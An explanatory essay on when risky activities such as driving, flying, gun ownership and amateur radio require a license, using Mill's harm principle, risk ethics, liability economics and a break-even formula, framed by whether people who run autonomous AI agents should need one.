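# Licenses for risky activities, and whether people who run autonomous AI agents should need one

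## What a license does, and four activities that need one

A license is permission from a public authority to do something that is otherwise illegal, and the authority can revoke it. Most risky activities rely instead on self-authorization, which means that people decide for themselves whether they may do them. Nobody checks a person's judgement before they climb a ladder, use a chainsaw or swim in the sea. Driving on a public road, piloting an aircraft, transmitting on the amateur radio bands and, in many places, buying or owning a gun do require a license, and a person who drives without one breaks the law even if they drive well.

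People now set AI agents to work on their computers and accounts without watching each thing the agents do. This raises the question of when people should not be allowed to judge their own fitness to run a risk. Before deciding whether people who run agents this way should need a license, it helps to know what a license is, because several weaker arrangements resemble one.

The National Governors Association, in *Levels of Occupational Regulation* (2022), classified the ways US states regulate jobs by whether the law reserves the job title and whether it reserves the work. A license reserves both. For example, nobody may practise medicine without a state license, and in 1889 the Supreme Court upheld the states' power to require one. Registration reserves the work but involves no test of fitness. In a state that registers building contractors, a contractor may start work after giving the state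 a name, an address and a description of the services offered. Voluntary certification reserves only the title. A medical assistant may work without a certificate, but may use the title "Certified Medical Assistant" only after meeting the standards of the professional association that awards it.

Authorization by rule is looser still, because everyone who follows the rules has permission without needing an individual license. The everyday example is Citizens Band (CB) radio, a short-range voice service with 40 channels. A single rule from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio in the United States, authorizes all eligible people at once (*Authorization to operate Personal Radio Services stations*, 2019). According to the FCC's guide to the service, almost anyone of any age is eligible, but a person under an FCC cease-and-desist order is not. Users must have a transmitter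 of a type that the FCC has certified, may not attach an amplifier, and must leave the channel alone for at least one minute after five minutes of continuous conversation.

An arrangement's name is a poor guide to whether it is a license. As the National Governors Association points out, a "certified nurse aide" needs the certificate to work in a nursing home, so the certificate is really a license. A US pilot's "certificate" is a license too, and so is the "registration" that the District of Columbia requires of gun owners. An arrangement is a license if a person may not lawfully go ahead without permission and someone judges their fitness before giving it.

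Nebraska's code, which the association quotes, is unusual in stating when a license is the right choice. It lists four conditions: the potential harm to the public must be large enough to justify restricting entry; practitioners must work so independently that nobody can supervise them closely; the law must be able to define the work clearly; and the work must not consist mainly of things that people in general do. Nebraska wrote these conditions for occupations. Private drivers, hobby pilots and radio amateurs sell nothing, so there must be some reason to license them other than protecting customers. Driving also arguably fails the last condition, because most adults do it.

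### The parts of a licensing system

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a former FCC chairman described a license as an act of exclusion that also grants privileges and imposes responsibilities. When the English Parliament began to license ale houses in 1552 to control "abuses and disorders", license holders also took on some responsibility for how their customers behaved. Modern licensing systems are more complex, but nearly all of them have the same elements.

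A license has to cover a defined activity, so that people can tell when they need it. In amateur radio, people need a license to transmit but not to listen. In aviation, a required pilot of a civil aircraft needs a license, but a passenger sitting next to the pilot does not.

A license also has an entry condition. The FCC's rules in *Amateur Radio Service*, part of the eCFR (the continuously updated online edition of US federal regulations), let anyone except a representative of a foreign government qualify by passing a written examination given by volunteer examiners. The eCFR's *Certification*, which covers pilots, requires training, tests and usually a medical certificate. Glider and balloon pilots don't need the medical certificate, and many sport pilots may use an ordinary driver's license instead.

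A successful applicant gets a set of privileges, which are the things that a given class of license allows its holder to do. Pilot certificates run from student through private and commercial to airline transport, and ratings on the certificate specify the kind of aircraft. A pilot also needs an instrument rating to take command in weather too poor for visual flight. Amateur radio has five license classes, of which the FCC still issues three to newcomers: Technician, General and Amateur Extra.

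License holders also have continuing duties. Pilots who lack the required recent flying experience may not use the privileges that depend on it. Radio amateurs must follow good engineering practice, give priority to emergency communications, and make their station and its records available to an FCC inspector on request.

Licensing works only if the authority can connect conduct to a person. Pilots must keep their certificate and photo identification within reach in the aircraft and show both to any federal, state or local police officer who asks. Each amateur radio operator gets a unique call sign, but CB users may choose their own pseudonym, since the FCC has no list of users to match it against.

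Finally, the holder can lose the license. A pilot may not fly on a suspended, revoked or expired certificate. The amateur rules also link loss to identification. If the FCC's messages bounce because a licensee gave a wrong email address, the FCC may revoke the station license or suspend the operator license. An authority cannot enforce its other rules against a holder it cannot reach. Losing a license usually involves some procedure. *Driver Licensing Law*, Perini's paper on US practice, describes the hearings that state officials hold on orders to suspend or revoke driver's licenses.

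### Driving, flying, firearms and amateur radio

The driver's license began as a receipt for a small tax, which in some places the local hardware store sold. Early motorists frightened horses and had accidents, and some people wanted rules for them, but the first licenses did not test fitness to drive. On Perini's account, the license only later became a means of dealing with problem drivers. A state motor vehicle agency now decides which people get one. People fear a crash that injures somebody else, such as a pedestrian on a crossing. That pedestrian is a third party, meaning someone exposed to a risk who neither runs the activity nor agreed to it.

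A pilot's license is also issued to a person, but it is tied much more closely to what that person flies and in what conditions. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which decides who gets a license, requires pilots of two small helicopters, the Robinson R-22 and R-44, to train on the hazards specific to those models, even if they already hold a helicopter rating. Licensing is meant to prevent crashes that kill passengers or people on the ground, and collisions with other aircraft. However, the FAA lets people fly very small single-seat machines, known as ultralights, without a pilot certificate.

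Firearm licensing is the least uniform of the four. US federal law requires no license of gun owners or buyers, according to a legal summary by Giffords, a group that campaigns for stricter gun laws, so the states decide. Thirteen states have enacted a permit to purchase, which a buyer must obtain before acquiring at least some kinds of gun. Illinois, Massachusetts and New York license ownership, and owners there must keep the license valid for as long as they have the gun. A Hawaii permit to buy a handgun covers one gun and lapses after ten days, so the authority has little left to withdraw after the sale. The Illinois State Police, by contrast, continuously check the holders of owner's cards against criminal and court records and can suspend or revoke a card. The public mainly fears deliberate violence, but also accidents and suicide, and the entry condition reflects this. Every applicant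 faces a background check, but Illinois and Michigan require no safety training.

In amateur radio, the FCC grants a person's operator license and the license for their primary station together. Each station must also have a control operator, the licensed person responsible for its transmissions, even if it is allowed to transmit with nobody at the controls. If the control operator is not the station's licensee, both are equally responsible. The main concern is interference rather than injury. Amateur operators share their bands; the FCC assigns no amateur frequency to any one station, and a careless transmission can drown out everyone else on the frequency. In the worst case, it disrupts a navigation or safety service, which the eCFR definition of harmful interference expressly covers.

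| Activity | What needs permission | Who decides in the US | What the applicant must show | What the public fears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | A person's driving on public roads | State motor vehicle agency | Knowledge of the rules, adequate eyesight, a road test | Crashes that injure other road users |
| Flying | A person's service as pilot, by kind of aircraft and conditions | FAA | Training, tests, usually medical fitness | Crashes that kill passengers or people on the ground |
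| Firearms | A purchase or continued ownership, depending on the state | State or local authorities, usually police; no federal license | An acceptable background; in some states safety training | Deliberate shootings, also accidents and suicide |
| Amateur radio | An operator and a station together | FCC, with volunteer examiners | A pass in a written examination | Interference with other users and with safety services |

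### Autonomous agents and their users

An AI agent is software, built around one or more AI models, that takes actions as well as producing answers. It uses other software, called tools, to take actions such as opening a web page, clicking a button, running a program or sending a message. An autonomous agent uses tools and accounts to take many such steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. The user is the individual who starts the agent and decides what it may do unsupervised. The provider is the company or project that supplies the model or the agent software.

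*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and treats it as a choice that developers make. Even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. The paper also separates autonomy from reach, the range of things an agent is able to do. Its example of high autonomy with almost no reach is an agent that runs unwatched in the background all day but can use only a calculator. For strangers who might be harmed, the combination to worry about is presumably high autonomy with wide reach.

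Feng and colleagues describe five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user. At the lowest level the user is an operator, who plans the work and calls on the agent for help, say to summarize a document. A collaborator shares the work with the agent, can edit its plan and can take over at any time. A consultant comments on the plan and answers questions while the agent does the work, and may pause it but may have no way to take over. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes the user at the fourth level as an approver, whom the agent needs only when it meets an obstacle it cannot resolve, and at the fifth as an observer, who watches while the agent makes all the decisions. At the consultant level, the user already no longer approves most steps, so an agent can be autonomous well short of the top level.

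Suppose a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a phone bill, and gives it access to an email account and a bank card. With step-by-step approval, the agent drafts a complaint and sends it only after the user has read and approved it. Without such approval, the agent writes to the phone company, reads the reply, perhaps accepts an offer and pays, and the user learns of this afterwards. The user has still decided in advance, in general terms, which accounts the agent can use, how much it may spend, and when it has to stop and ask. If those decisions were poor, the user may find out only after the messages have been sent and the money spent. At present, users generally authorize themselves to make these decisions.

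This has become ordinary with coding agents. A study of Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, covered about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. The Decoder reported from Anthropic's usage data that new users let the agent run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and that experienced users gave it more freedom. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on its individual and team plans run in "auto mode" from August 14, 2026, unless the user has chosen a different setting. In that mode, an automatic classifier checks each action the agent tries to take, so the agent doesn't have to keep stopping to ask the user. Anthropic left the mode off at first for large organizations, to give their administrators time to review the change. People working alone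 have no administrator and decide for themselves whether to keep the new default.

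## Finding out who bears the risk and who agreed to it

A person who climbs a ladder carelessly is usually the one who gets hurt, but a user who lets an agent send messages and spend money unwatched may leave someone else to deal with the result. Most arguments about when the state may require permission start from this difference between risk to oneself and risk to others. Its best-known statement is in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859).

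### The harm principle and the limit of consent

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may compel a competent adult only "to prevent harm to others". Philosophers call this the harm principle. If someone is about to do something foolish that endangers only themselves, others may warn them or argue and plead with them, but may not force them to stop. Mill excluded children, who need protection from their own actions.

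The principle also protects conduct that affects other people, as long as they take part with "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent". For example, two climbers who share a rope both know that either could kill the other. The word "undeceived" matters for licensing because a passenger who wrongly believes that the pilot is trained has not agreed to the risk of flying with an untrained one. Consent also covers only the person who gives it. Two friends may agree to race their cars, and that may be enough to justify the risk to each other, but a cyclist coming the other way has not agreed to it.

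On Mill's view, when people don't know the risk they are taking, that is normally a reason to inform them. His example is a person about to step onto a bridge that the authorities know to be unsafe. If there is no time for a warning, an officer may seize the person, who presumably does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the officer should give a warning and then let the person cross, unless the person is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. Similarly, a label on a bottle of poison informs people without stopping them from buying it.

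A risk to others doesn't automatically justify a license. Poison can be used for murder, but Mill opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because this would make poison always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. He preferred that sellers record the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. He supported licensing pubs, because offenses against other people often start there. He would have let only people known or vouched for as respectable sell drink for consumption on the premises, and would have withdrawn the license of a landlord who repeatedly allowed breaches of the peace. But he objected to limiting the number of pubs just to make drink harder to get.

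### The objection that almost every act affects others

Mill anticipated the objection that nobody lives in isolation. A climber who falls may leave a grieving family, unpaid debts and a bill for the rescue. If effects like these count as harm to others, the principle protects almost no activity.

Mill conceded that the effects are real, but asked whether the person has broken a definite obligation. Nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but a police officer who is drunk on duty should be. A man who spends the money his family needs on drink deserves blame for failing to support them, and would deserve the same blame if he had put the money into a prudent investment. Vaguer injuries, such as setting a bad example, are an inconvenience that society can bear for the sake of freedom. The law may intervene when there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual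 or to the public.

This seems a good answer to the points about grief and bad example. It helps less with driving, because every driver puts pedestrians at some risk on every trip, and Mill did not say how large or how definite a risk must be before the law may act on it.

### Whether a risk that comes to nothing wrongs anyone

Most trips by unlicensed drivers presumably end without a crash. The law punishes those drivers anyway, so it matters whether they have done anything to the people they passed.

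Negligence law generally gives no claim to people who are exposed to a risk but not harmed. Adar and Perry argue in *Negligence Without Harm* (2023) that these people should be able to sue, because anyone who exposes another person to a foreseeable and unreasonable risk wrongs that person even if no harm follows. If they are right, a reckless driver wrongs the people on the pavement before hitting anybody. Their rule would not cover unlicensed drivers who drive well and create no unreasonable risk, but a licensing law does.

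One way to explain the wrong is to count risk itself as a harm. Zhou (2024) defends this view in *Undesirably risky affairs*, while acknowledging that it is widely unpopular. On Zhou's account, exposing people to a risk they do not want can harm them. But people mostly want to avoid risk because they want to avoid injury. If no injury follows and they never learn of the danger, it is hard to say what they have lost.

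Others appeal to rights. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, starts with someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping person. The gun doesn't fire and the sleeper never finds out. Even so, a bystander could rightly have used force to stop the player, which suggests that the sleeper has a right not to be put at risk. But making toast also puts the neighbors at risk, because a toaster can start a fire. A right against all risk would forbid nearly everything, which philosophers call the paralysis problem.

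The natural fix is to set a threshold for acceptable risk. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, most people think it is unacceptable to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian but acceptable to drive with a 1 in 1 billion chance. Smith describes two cases that pose problems for any threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 1 in 500,000. Somebody loads one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers, picks a revolver at random, spins the cylinder, aims at the sleeper and pulls the trigger. The risk is 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold, but pulling the trigger still seems nothing like making toast.

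The other case concerns risks that many people share. A man can dump a toxic chemical in a pond, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harming his only neighbor, or in a river, with a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of harming each of a million people downstream. A threshold between those two figures would mean that only dumping in the pond violates anyone's right. But if the risks are independent, the chance that dumping in the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent. This case matters more to a regulator because driving, much like dumping in the river, exposes many people to a small risk each.

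One response, which Smith attributes to the philosopher David McCarthy, is that every imposed risk infringes a right, but good enough reasons can make the infringement permissible. Smith replies that rights then count for very little, since a wish for toast can outweigh them. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, considers a version in which people who infringe the right owe compensation, and finds serious practical problems with both compensation and a threshold. Holm concludes that the paralysis problem seems to defeat the right unless someone can adequately explain where the threshold lies.

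Smith proposes judging a risk by how much explanation the harm would need if it happened. If the sleeper died, the death would need no special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber. If a neighbor died because somebody made toast, people would look for faulty wiring or a gas leak. Smith suggests that we have a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm that would need no special explanation, however improbable that harm is.

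Smith doesn't discuss licensing, but the idea fits it fairly well. People ask what went wrong when a trained, sober driver kills a pedestrian, but hardly anyone needs to ask when the driver had never driven before and took a car into city traffic. But a government cannot disregard thousands of deaths a year just because each one has an explanation. Regulators also need probability to take the number of deaths into account, and Smith accepts it as another legitimate way to think about risk.

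I don't think a legislature has to settle these disputes before it licenses anything.

These philosophers disagree about why endangering a stranger is wrong and how small a risk must be to be permissible, but none of them thinks a lucky outcome makes Russian roulette acceptable. For a licensing decision, it is usually enough to know roughly how large the risk is, who bears it and whether they agreed to it.

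### The ultralight exemption

The FAA had to work out who bore the risk of single-seat ultralights and who had agreed to it. In 1974 it issued safety recommendations for hang gliders, and it relied on them until the early 1980s. Meanwhile, people began to add engines and controls. By 1982, when the FAA replaced the recommendations with a rule, powered hang gliders could climb above 10,000 feet and fly faster than 50 knots (58 miles per hour), according to the rule's preamble, *Part 103-Ultralight Vehicles*.

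The agency gave three examples from 1981 of ultralights endangering other people. In March, a twin-engine plane flew at night between two unlit ultralights near the end of a runway at Winter Haven, Florida. In April, the captain of a Western Airlines Boeing 727 reported a near miss near the Phoenix airport. In May, a pilot flying on instruments near Paso Robles, California, had to swerve to avoid an ultralight at 7,000 feet in poor weather.

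The FAA responded with limits on the machine and on where and when people may fly it, and did not test the pilots. The current text, in the eCFR's *Part 103—Ultralight Vehicles* (1982), keeps the main limits:

- The machine carries one person, for sport or recreation only.
- A powered ultralight weighs less than 254 pounds empty, holds at most 5 gallons of fuel and cannot exceed 55 knots in level flight.
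- The pilot flies in daylight or, with a warning light, in twilight, stays in sight of the ground and gives way to all aircraft.
- The pilot keeps away from congested areas and open-air crowds, and needs permission from air traffic control to enter the busier airspace around airports.

Within these limits, the pilot needs no certificate, medical examination, knowledge or experience.

The limit of one occupant is based on consent. The FAA assumed that someone who chooses to fly an uncertified machine alone, without qualifications, is fully aware of the risks. It could not assume this of a passenger from the general public, who would probably think the pilot had a license. The agency compared the lone flyer to a scuba diver or a moped driver, who accepts responsibility for their own safety. This is very close to Mill's condition that consent must be "undeceived", although the preamble doesn't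 mention Mill.

The presumption about the lone flyer has weaknesses. The rule sets no minimum age, so it covers children, whom Mill expressly left out. Even adults may know less than the FAA assumed. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US air accidents, reported in *Safety Recommendation(s) A-85-11 through -14* (1985) that some owners were not receiving important safety information. Nobody had a full list of owners, so people who bought used ultralights often missed it.

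The board investigated 177 ultralight accidents between March 1983 and September 1984, including every fatal accident with a powered ultralight. Ninety-three people died in 88 of these accidents, so nearly all the fatal ones killed a single person. Eighty percent of all 177 accidents caused no property damage, and most happened where they would not threaten controlled air traffic. These findings support the FAA's view that ultralight flyers mainly endanger themselves. But the percentages are only a rough guide, because the board chose the nonfatal accidents for their obvious safety problems.

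Accident figures also leave out near collisions, so the board looked at 34 incidents reported to a NASA safety database between May 1978 and June 1984. Thirty were near collisions or other hazardous conflicts with aircraft at or near airports, and 13 of those involved aircraft carrying passengers. Eighteen incidents came before the rule took effect in October 1982, or about one every three months. The other 16 came after it, or roughly three every four months. The number of ultralights was growing quickly, so the increase doesn't show that the rule made things worse, but it gives no sign that the rule had solved the problem.

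The board also found people using ultralights to herd sheep, patrol farmland and give paid rides, all of which the rule forbade. Ultralight organizations had set up voluntary training and registration programs, as the FAA had hoped, but very few flyers took part. The board concluded that the potential for serious harm to the public justified pilot certification, registration and airworthiness standards, but more than forty years later the rule still requires none of them.

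The near misses are the best argument for the board's position, because the people in the other aircraft had not agreed to the risk. The deaths are a much weaker argument, at least for anyone who accepts the harm principle. The FAA's exemption makes sense as long as ultralight flyers stay away from everyone else, but the board presented evidence that some did not.

### Driving on private land

Driving has a similar exemption. California's Vehicle Code requires a license for driving on a highway, which it defines as a publicly maintained way open to public vehicle traffic. A rancher's unlicensed teenager can therefore drive a pickup across the family's fields without breaking the licensing law. But the law can also require a license on private land. California requires one in off-street parking facilities, and Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 requires one on any road the public has access to,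 whoever owns it.

Location matters because it affects whether strangers are likely to be present. The owner of a closed field can decide who comes in and warn them about the driver, but nobody can ask every pedestrian on a public road for consent. Still, location is only a rough substitute for consent, because a farm worker or visiting child in the field may not know that the driver has never had a lesson.

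People who are exempt from the license still have other duties. California's ban on drunk driving also applies on private land, and ultralight pilots may not create a hazard to other people anywhere.

### Who gets hurt

About 22 percent of the people killed in motor vehicle crashes in the United States in 2024 were walking, cycling or otherwise outside a motor vehicle. *Fatality Facts 2024*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, lists 39,254 deaths in total. The federal road safety agency's table *Vehicle Occupants Killed, by Age, Person Type, and Sex* lists 30,701 people killed in or on a motor vehicle, including 6,228 motorcyclists, which leaves about 8,550 who were outside one.

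The true share of outsiders is higher, since many of the people who died in vehicles were in a car that someone else hit. This is clearest in crashes involving large trucks. In 2024, only 17 percent of the people who died in those crashes were in the truck, while 70 percent were in other vehicles and 12 percent were outside any vehicle, according to NHTSA's *Quick Facts 2024*. A driver's own passengers are harder to classify, because they chose to get in but, like the FAA's hypothetical air passenger, probably assumed that the driver had a license.

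In private flying, as with ultralights, most of the people who die are on board, but a private plane can also kill many strangers. In August 1986, a small private plane entered controlled airspace near Los Angeles without clearance and hit an Aeroméxico airliner over the suburb of Cerritos. The crash killed the small plane's pilot and two companions, 64 people on the airliner and 15 on the ground. The small plane's pilot had a license, so licensing doesn't always prevent such harm.

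Most gun deaths in the United States are suicides, so the victim is not an outsider. According to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, about 46,700 people died of gunshot wounds in 2023. About 27,300 (58 percent) died by suicide, about 17,900 (38 percent) were victims of homicide, and about 1 percent died in accidents. The homicides alone still outnumber the road deaths of people outside vehicles by about two to one.

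Amateur radio rarely kills anyone. An operator can get an electric shock or fall from an antenna mast, but the main harm to outsiders is interference.

### Where the law protects people from themselves

The harm principle doesn't explain everything that governments do in these fields. A law that makes adult motorcyclists wear helmets mainly protects the riders, so its supporters need some reason other than harm to strangers. Of the motorcyclists who died in 2024 and whose helmet use was known, 34 percent were not wearing a helmet. The National Transportation Safety Board pointed out that glider and balloon pilots need certificates even though they too fly for sport. Testing these pilots protects other people in the air, but it also protects a pilot flying alone.

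The ultralight rule protects flyers more gently. Parachutes and similar safety devices don't count toward the weight limit, so a flyer can carry one without losing the exemption. The FAA also raised the limit for powered machines from the 155 pounds it first proposed, partly because heavier designs were often stronger and easier to control.

Suicide is the hardest case, because Mill's rule against protecting adults from themselves had an exception for people too agitated to reflect. Someone in a short-lived crisis may fit that exception, and a permit that delays a purchase might then be closer to holding a person back from the broken bridge than to overruling a settled choice. The rule covers only adults, so it doesn't apply to a teenager who uses a parent's gun. But some adults who kill themselves have thought about it for a long time, and the exception is much harder to apply to them. Someone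 who accepts only the harm principle therefore can't count all 27,300 suicides in favor of gun permits, and has to rely more on the homicides.

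## Asking whether a license is worth its cost

An activity that endangers strangers may justify some kind of rule, but not necessarily a license. A legislature can instead ban particular acts such as drunk driving, require people to carry insurance, or leave the injured to sue. A license goes further than a ban on drunk driving because it also burdens people who would never have hurt anyone.

### Danger, competence and a usable test

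In *Licensing Parents*, the philosopher LaFollette (1980) proposed that parents should need a license, and began by working out why drivers and doctors need one. LaFollette settled on three conditions: the activity can harm others, doing it safely takes competence, and there is a moderately reliable way to find out who has that competence. LaFollette thought that regulating an activity that meets the first two conditions is desirable in theory, but that the state should not do so without a usable test.

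Licensing tests make mistakes. Some good drivers freeze during the driving test, and some bad ones pass because they get lucky or because the examiner can't see that they are irresponsible. LaFollette argues that how accurate a test must be depends on what is at stake. It must be extremely accurate if the activity can do only a little harm and the rule would restrict people severely, but it can be much rougher if the possible harm is great and the restriction minor. Designing an adequate test is also easier because it only has to exclude very bad performers, not rank everyone else.

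A test that predicts harm fairly well can still exclude many harmless people. LaFollette cited a hospital questionnaire in Nashville that placed 20 percent of interviewees in a risk group. A year later, serious breakdowns between parent and child were four to five times as common in that group as in the low-risk group. Suppose the low-risk rate was 2 percent. The rate in the risk group would then be 8 to 10 percent, so at least nine out of ten people in that group would have had no breakdown.

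Driving meets all three conditions fairly well. So does flying, where an examiner can watch a candidate handle the aircraft. Amateur radio meets them less strongly. A written exam can check whether an applicant knows how to prevent interference. The harm from interference is usually small, but the burden of getting a license is also small, since anyone who fails can study and try again.

Firearms fit the conditions worst. Competent handling and storage prevent accidents, but very few US gun deaths are accidental. People who shoot others deliberately do not usually lack skill, and better marksmanship would make them more dangerous. A relevant test for them would have to assess intentions or temperament, which is much harder to design than a road test.

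The conditions also cover too many activities. Cycling meets them, because a cyclist can injure a pedestrian and cycling takes some competence, which an examiner could easily test. Hardly anyone wants to license cyclists, presumably because they do much less harm than drivers and a license would put many people off cycling. LaFollette's conditions identify activities that a state might reasonably license, but someone still has to compare the harm a license would prevent with the burden it would impose. LaFollette was willing to accept a weaker scheme for parents if it protected children adequately, such as tax incentives for those who got a license and closer scrutiny of those who didn't.

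### Checking in advance or suing afterwards

If people had to pay for all the harm they caused, fear of a lawsuit might make them careful without any license. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Steven Shavell (1983), lists four considerations in choosing between lawsuits and safety rules: whether the authority or the people involved know more about the risk, whether those people could pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run. Inability to pay matters especially with individuals, who can easily cause damage worth more than their assets and insurance together (Shavell 1986, *The Judgment Proof Problem*). An uninsured driver with $20,000 to lose has no more to fear from a $5 million claim than from a $50,000 one. Someone who causes harm and can't be found has even less to fear, which Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan call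 the "disappearing defendant" problem in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*. Lawsuits have a cost advantage, which Shavell (2012) demonstrates in a simple model, because courts examine people's conduct only after harm has occurred, while regulators have to check people who never hurt anyone. Regulators also lack full knowledge of each person's situation, and in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell found that using both methods together is generally better than relying on either alone.

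Compulsory insurance covers much of the harm that drivers couldn't pay for themselves, without requiring anyone to pass a test, and insurers can charge more to drivers with bad records. But insurance doesn't help victims find a driver who has fled, and money cannot fully make up for a death. A license is therefore most useful where losses are large or irreversible, or where it makes people easier to trace.

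### License holders who want fewer competitors

In *Capitalism and Freedom*, the economist Milton Friedman (1962) argued that licensing mostly serves the people who already have licenses, because a trade almost inevitably turns it into a way to keep out competitors and raise prices. Barbers, for example, care a great deal about the rules for barbering, but their customers spend so little time or money at the barber's that few will go to the legislature to oppose a new requirement. The trade therefore asks for the license and then runs the board that grants it.

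Much of Friedman's evidence came from the legal scholar Walter Gellhorn, who found that three quarters of US licensing boards consisted entirely of license holders. None of the 18 states in a 1929 study required barbers to attend a barber college, but by the time Gellhorn wrote, states typically required at least 1,000 hours of instruction at one, followed by an apprenticeship. Friedman's main example was medicine. During the Great Depression, a council of the American Medical Association told medical schools that they were admitting more students than they could train properly, and every school cut its admissions within a year or two.

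Friedman preferred voluntary certification to licensing because customers could still hire someone without a certificate. However, he conceded that harm to third parties is a better argument for a license than protecting customers from their own choices. An incompetent doctor might set off an epidemic among people who never chose that doctor. Certification would not protect them, or a pedestrian who has no say in who is driving a car.

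The objection is much weaker for private drivers than for barbers. Drivers don't sell anything to each other, and they don't run the agency that tests newcomers. Driving schools do gain from longer compulsory training, so a legislature should be wary when they ask for it. Amateur radio is somewhat closer to Friedman's description, because the volunteer examiners are license holders who share the bands with the people they admit. But they don't earn more by failing anyone.

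Commercial radio licenses are a better example of what Friedman feared. The former FCC chairman who wrote for Brookings described how the FCC once expected broadcasters to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices, and how the industry got these expectations weakened or removed. The licenses gave their holders economic power, which the holders used to gain political power. An authority can reduce this danger by licensing everyone who passes and not limiting the number of licenses.

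### Compensating people who cannot get a license

LaFollette thought that refusing a license to someone who hasn't shown competence violates no right, because people have a right to drive only if they can drive competently. Most people whom an examiner wrongly fails can retake the test. But practice doesn't help someone whose epileptic seizures make driving dangerous.

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that society might owe something to a person who is banned from driving because of epilepsy. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) pointed out that any particular driver with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nobody can tell in advance which drivers will be harmless, and he asked why those drivers should bear the full burden of other people's ignorance. Where daily life depends on cars, a ban leaves them paying for taxis or a chauffeur. Under Nozick's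 principle of compensation, the people who become safer must make up for the disadvantage they impose on those they forbid to act.

Nozick argued that society may have a right to forbid something only if it pays compensation. He was replying to the objection that society either has the right to forbid the driving and owes nothing, or doesn't have the right and should stop forbidding it.

Nozick did not apply the principle to every ban. He thought no compensation is owed to someone who is stopped from playing Russian roulette on another person, or to a manufacturer who has to give up a dangerous process but has other profitable ones. He first tried to explain this by saying that nearly everyone drives, while hardly anyone does these other things. But Russian roulette can also be described as "having fun", which nearly everyone does, so the answer depends on the description. Nozick therefore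 turned to whether the ban leaves someone at a disadvantage compared with the normal situation.

Handfield, in *Nozick, prohibition, and no-fault motor insurance*, notes that Nozick admitted to having no theory of disadvantage, and infers that the standard must be objective. By that standard, a person with epilepsy might get taxi fares but nothing for losing the pleasure of driving. A hobby pilot or radio amateur who was refused a license would probably get nothing, since most people manage without either hobby. England's Transport Act 2000 provides something close to Nozick's taxi fares by giving free off-peak bus travel to people who would be refused a driving license on medical grounds other than persistent misuse of drugs or alcohol.

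Nozick also concluded that a ban should not go ahead if the extra safety is worth less to the people it protects than what the people it restricts would lose. In that case, the protected group won't be willing to pay enough compensation.

### A break-even test

The same comparison is possible for a license, using yearly averages per person covered. The people covered are everyone who would carry out the activity if no license were necessary. The license is worth its cost if

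q·r·p·L > q·k + d

where

- p is the chance that a person seriously harms others in a year;
- L is the average loss to others when that happens;
- r is the share of this harm that the license prevents among people who comply;
- q is the share of people who comply;
- k is the yearly cost of complying, including training, fees and time;
- d is the average value lost because the license deters or excludes people.

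Without a license, each person causes an expected yearly loss of p·L to others. The license removes a share r of that loss, but only among the share q of people who comply, which gives the left-hand side. Each person who complies pays k. The value lost, d, is an average over everyone covered, so a heavy loss to a few people can look small. People who give up the activity count as complying, and the harm they no longer cause counts toward r. Any cost of running the scheme that fees don't cover also belongs on the right-hand side.

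A license's estimated benefit depends on which other rules it is compared with. If compulsory insurance and a ban on drunk driving would already prevent some of the harm, r should include only the additional harm that the license prevents. Otherwise we would overstate the license's benefit by counting harm that cheaper rules could prevent.

Applying the test to driving requires an estimate of p·L. *The Accident Externality from Driving* (Edlin and Karaca-Mandic, 2005) estimates how much one more typical driver adds to other drivers' insurance costs. It compares insurance costs with traffic density across US states from 1987 to 1995, allowing for lasting differences between states and for nationwide trends. In California, one more driver cost the others between $1,725 and $3,239 a year in 1996 dollars, depending on the model, with standard errors of roughly a third to a half of the estimate.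 Edlin and Karaca-Mandic (2007) later issued an erratum to the published version, and *Traffic congestion and accident externality* (Saito, Kato and Shimane, 2010) gives their California range as $1,725 to $2,432. The lower figure of $1,725, which appears in both ranges, is therefore safer to use.

The other values here are invented for illustration. Suppose that 90 percent of people comply and that complying costs them $100 a year, with the cost of learning and testing spread over their driving lives. Suppose also that 2 in every 100 people who would otherwise drive fail the test or give up, and that each loses $5,000 a year by not driving, which makes d $100. The right-hand side is then 0.9 × $100 + $100 = $190. The left-hand side is 0.9 × r × $1,725, or about $1,553 × r. The license breaks even if it prevents about 12 percent of the harm. Whether driving tests prevent that much is an empirical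 question.

Even a license that is easily worth its cost leaves each of those two people $5,000 a year worse off. Compensating them in full would cost each of the other 98 about $102 a year, which is affordable if the license prevents much more than 12 percent of the harm.

### Why the driving figure is not what a license prevents

Edlin and Karaca-Mandic measured the effect of a driver's presence on the road, not of a driver's incompetence. In their example, two cars collide after one goes through a red light and the other through a green one. The crash would not have happened if either driver had taken the subway, so they count each driver as having caused all of it. A driving test would ideally keep only the first driver off the road. Their model also treats all drivers as equally skilled, so it cannot show how much harm the worst ones do. The $1,725 is roughly what other drivers would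 save if a typical driver stopped driving, but licensing leaves nearly all typical drivers on the road.

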